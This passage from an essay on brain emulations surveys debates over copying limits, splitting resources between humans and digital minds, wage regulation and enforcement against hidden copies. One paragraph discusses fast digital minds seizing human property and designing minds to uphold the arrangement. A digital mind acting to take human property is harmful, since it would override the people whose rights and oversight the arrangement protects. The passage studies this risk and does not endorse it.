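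Shulman and Bostrom think limits on copying could be fair if humans would accept the same limits in the same position. They imagine people who could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely restrict this, perhaps by making parents deposit enough money to support each child. Requiring a similar deposit for each copy would protect the basic income without treating ems as inferior.

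They also see room for a generous compromise. If digital minds received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent, the digital minds would lose almost nothing and humans could still be very rich. For instance, an economy that doubled every month for 17 months would grow to about 130,000 times its original size, and 0.01 per cent of it would be about 13 times the entire original economy.

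Such a bargain would be hard to keep. Caplan notes that many generations of fast ems would pass in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he calculates, the risk would be about 40 per cent a year. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement, but acknowledge that designing minds to consent in advance may be wrong. Parents teach their children to respect property, but many people would object if parents edited a child's genes to guarantee it. Employers of ems could start by copying people who already respect property, which seems easier to defend.

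### The case for regulation

Hughes thinks governments should decide which kinds of worker the market rewards. He accepts that the scenario is possible but calls it a "dismal, elitist utopia", and argues for slowing the transition, limiting copying and redistributing wealth. He also proposes a 50-hour limit on the working week, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a rule that emulated minds spend at least 30 per cent of their computing time on themselves.

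The 50-hour limit would do nothing for a copy that exists for 70 minutes, but the 30 per cent rule would give it another 30 minutes to itself. An hour's work by a task copy would take 1.67 run-hours instead of 1.17. A persisting worker takes 2.0, which would be only 1.2 times as much as the task copy instead of 1.7 times. Employers would then keep many more workers who remembered their lives, because a small benefit from experience would make up the difference.

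Hanson denied that he opposed redistribution, but asked who would count as poor. A clan of 100 million members who each earn a bare living is very poor if the government counts individuals and very rich if it counts clans. Humans would have far higher incomes than ems but would also need far more to survive. Hughes answered that money should go from rich to poor whatever their number or kind, but this leaves open how to measure who is rich and who is poor.

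Hanson also argued that forcing wages far above the cost of hardware would prevent most ems from ever existing, and he counted the loss of so many worthwhile lives against the policy. Hughes replied that only existing people have rights, so not creating someone wrongs nobody. Even a government that accepts Hughes's view has to decide how many ems to allow, because it can't raise wages much while anyone is free to make more workers.

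Enforcement would be hard in either case. In Hanson's example, running an em costs 1 dollar a year and the legal wage is 100 dollars a year. A businessman who needs 10,000 workers would have to pay them a million dollars a year. If he secretly ran 10,000 copies of himself instead, he would pay 10,000 dollars plus the cost of hiding the computers, and none of the copies would be likely to complain. Hanson concluded that governments would have to inspect nearly every suitable computer and prevent any country from becoming a haven for cheap copies. Hughes agreed that this would require global governance, but he hoped that better technology would make inspection cheaper and less intrusive.

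Forgetful inspectors could search private computers for hidden workers, but if they found John's 10,000 copies, the police would have to decide what to do with them. If the police switched off the computer, they would end the lives of the people the law was meant to protect. If they freed the copies, the new citizens would need hardware, income and some share of a vote. The court could make John pay for their upkeep, which at 1 dollar each would cost him no more than he was already spending.
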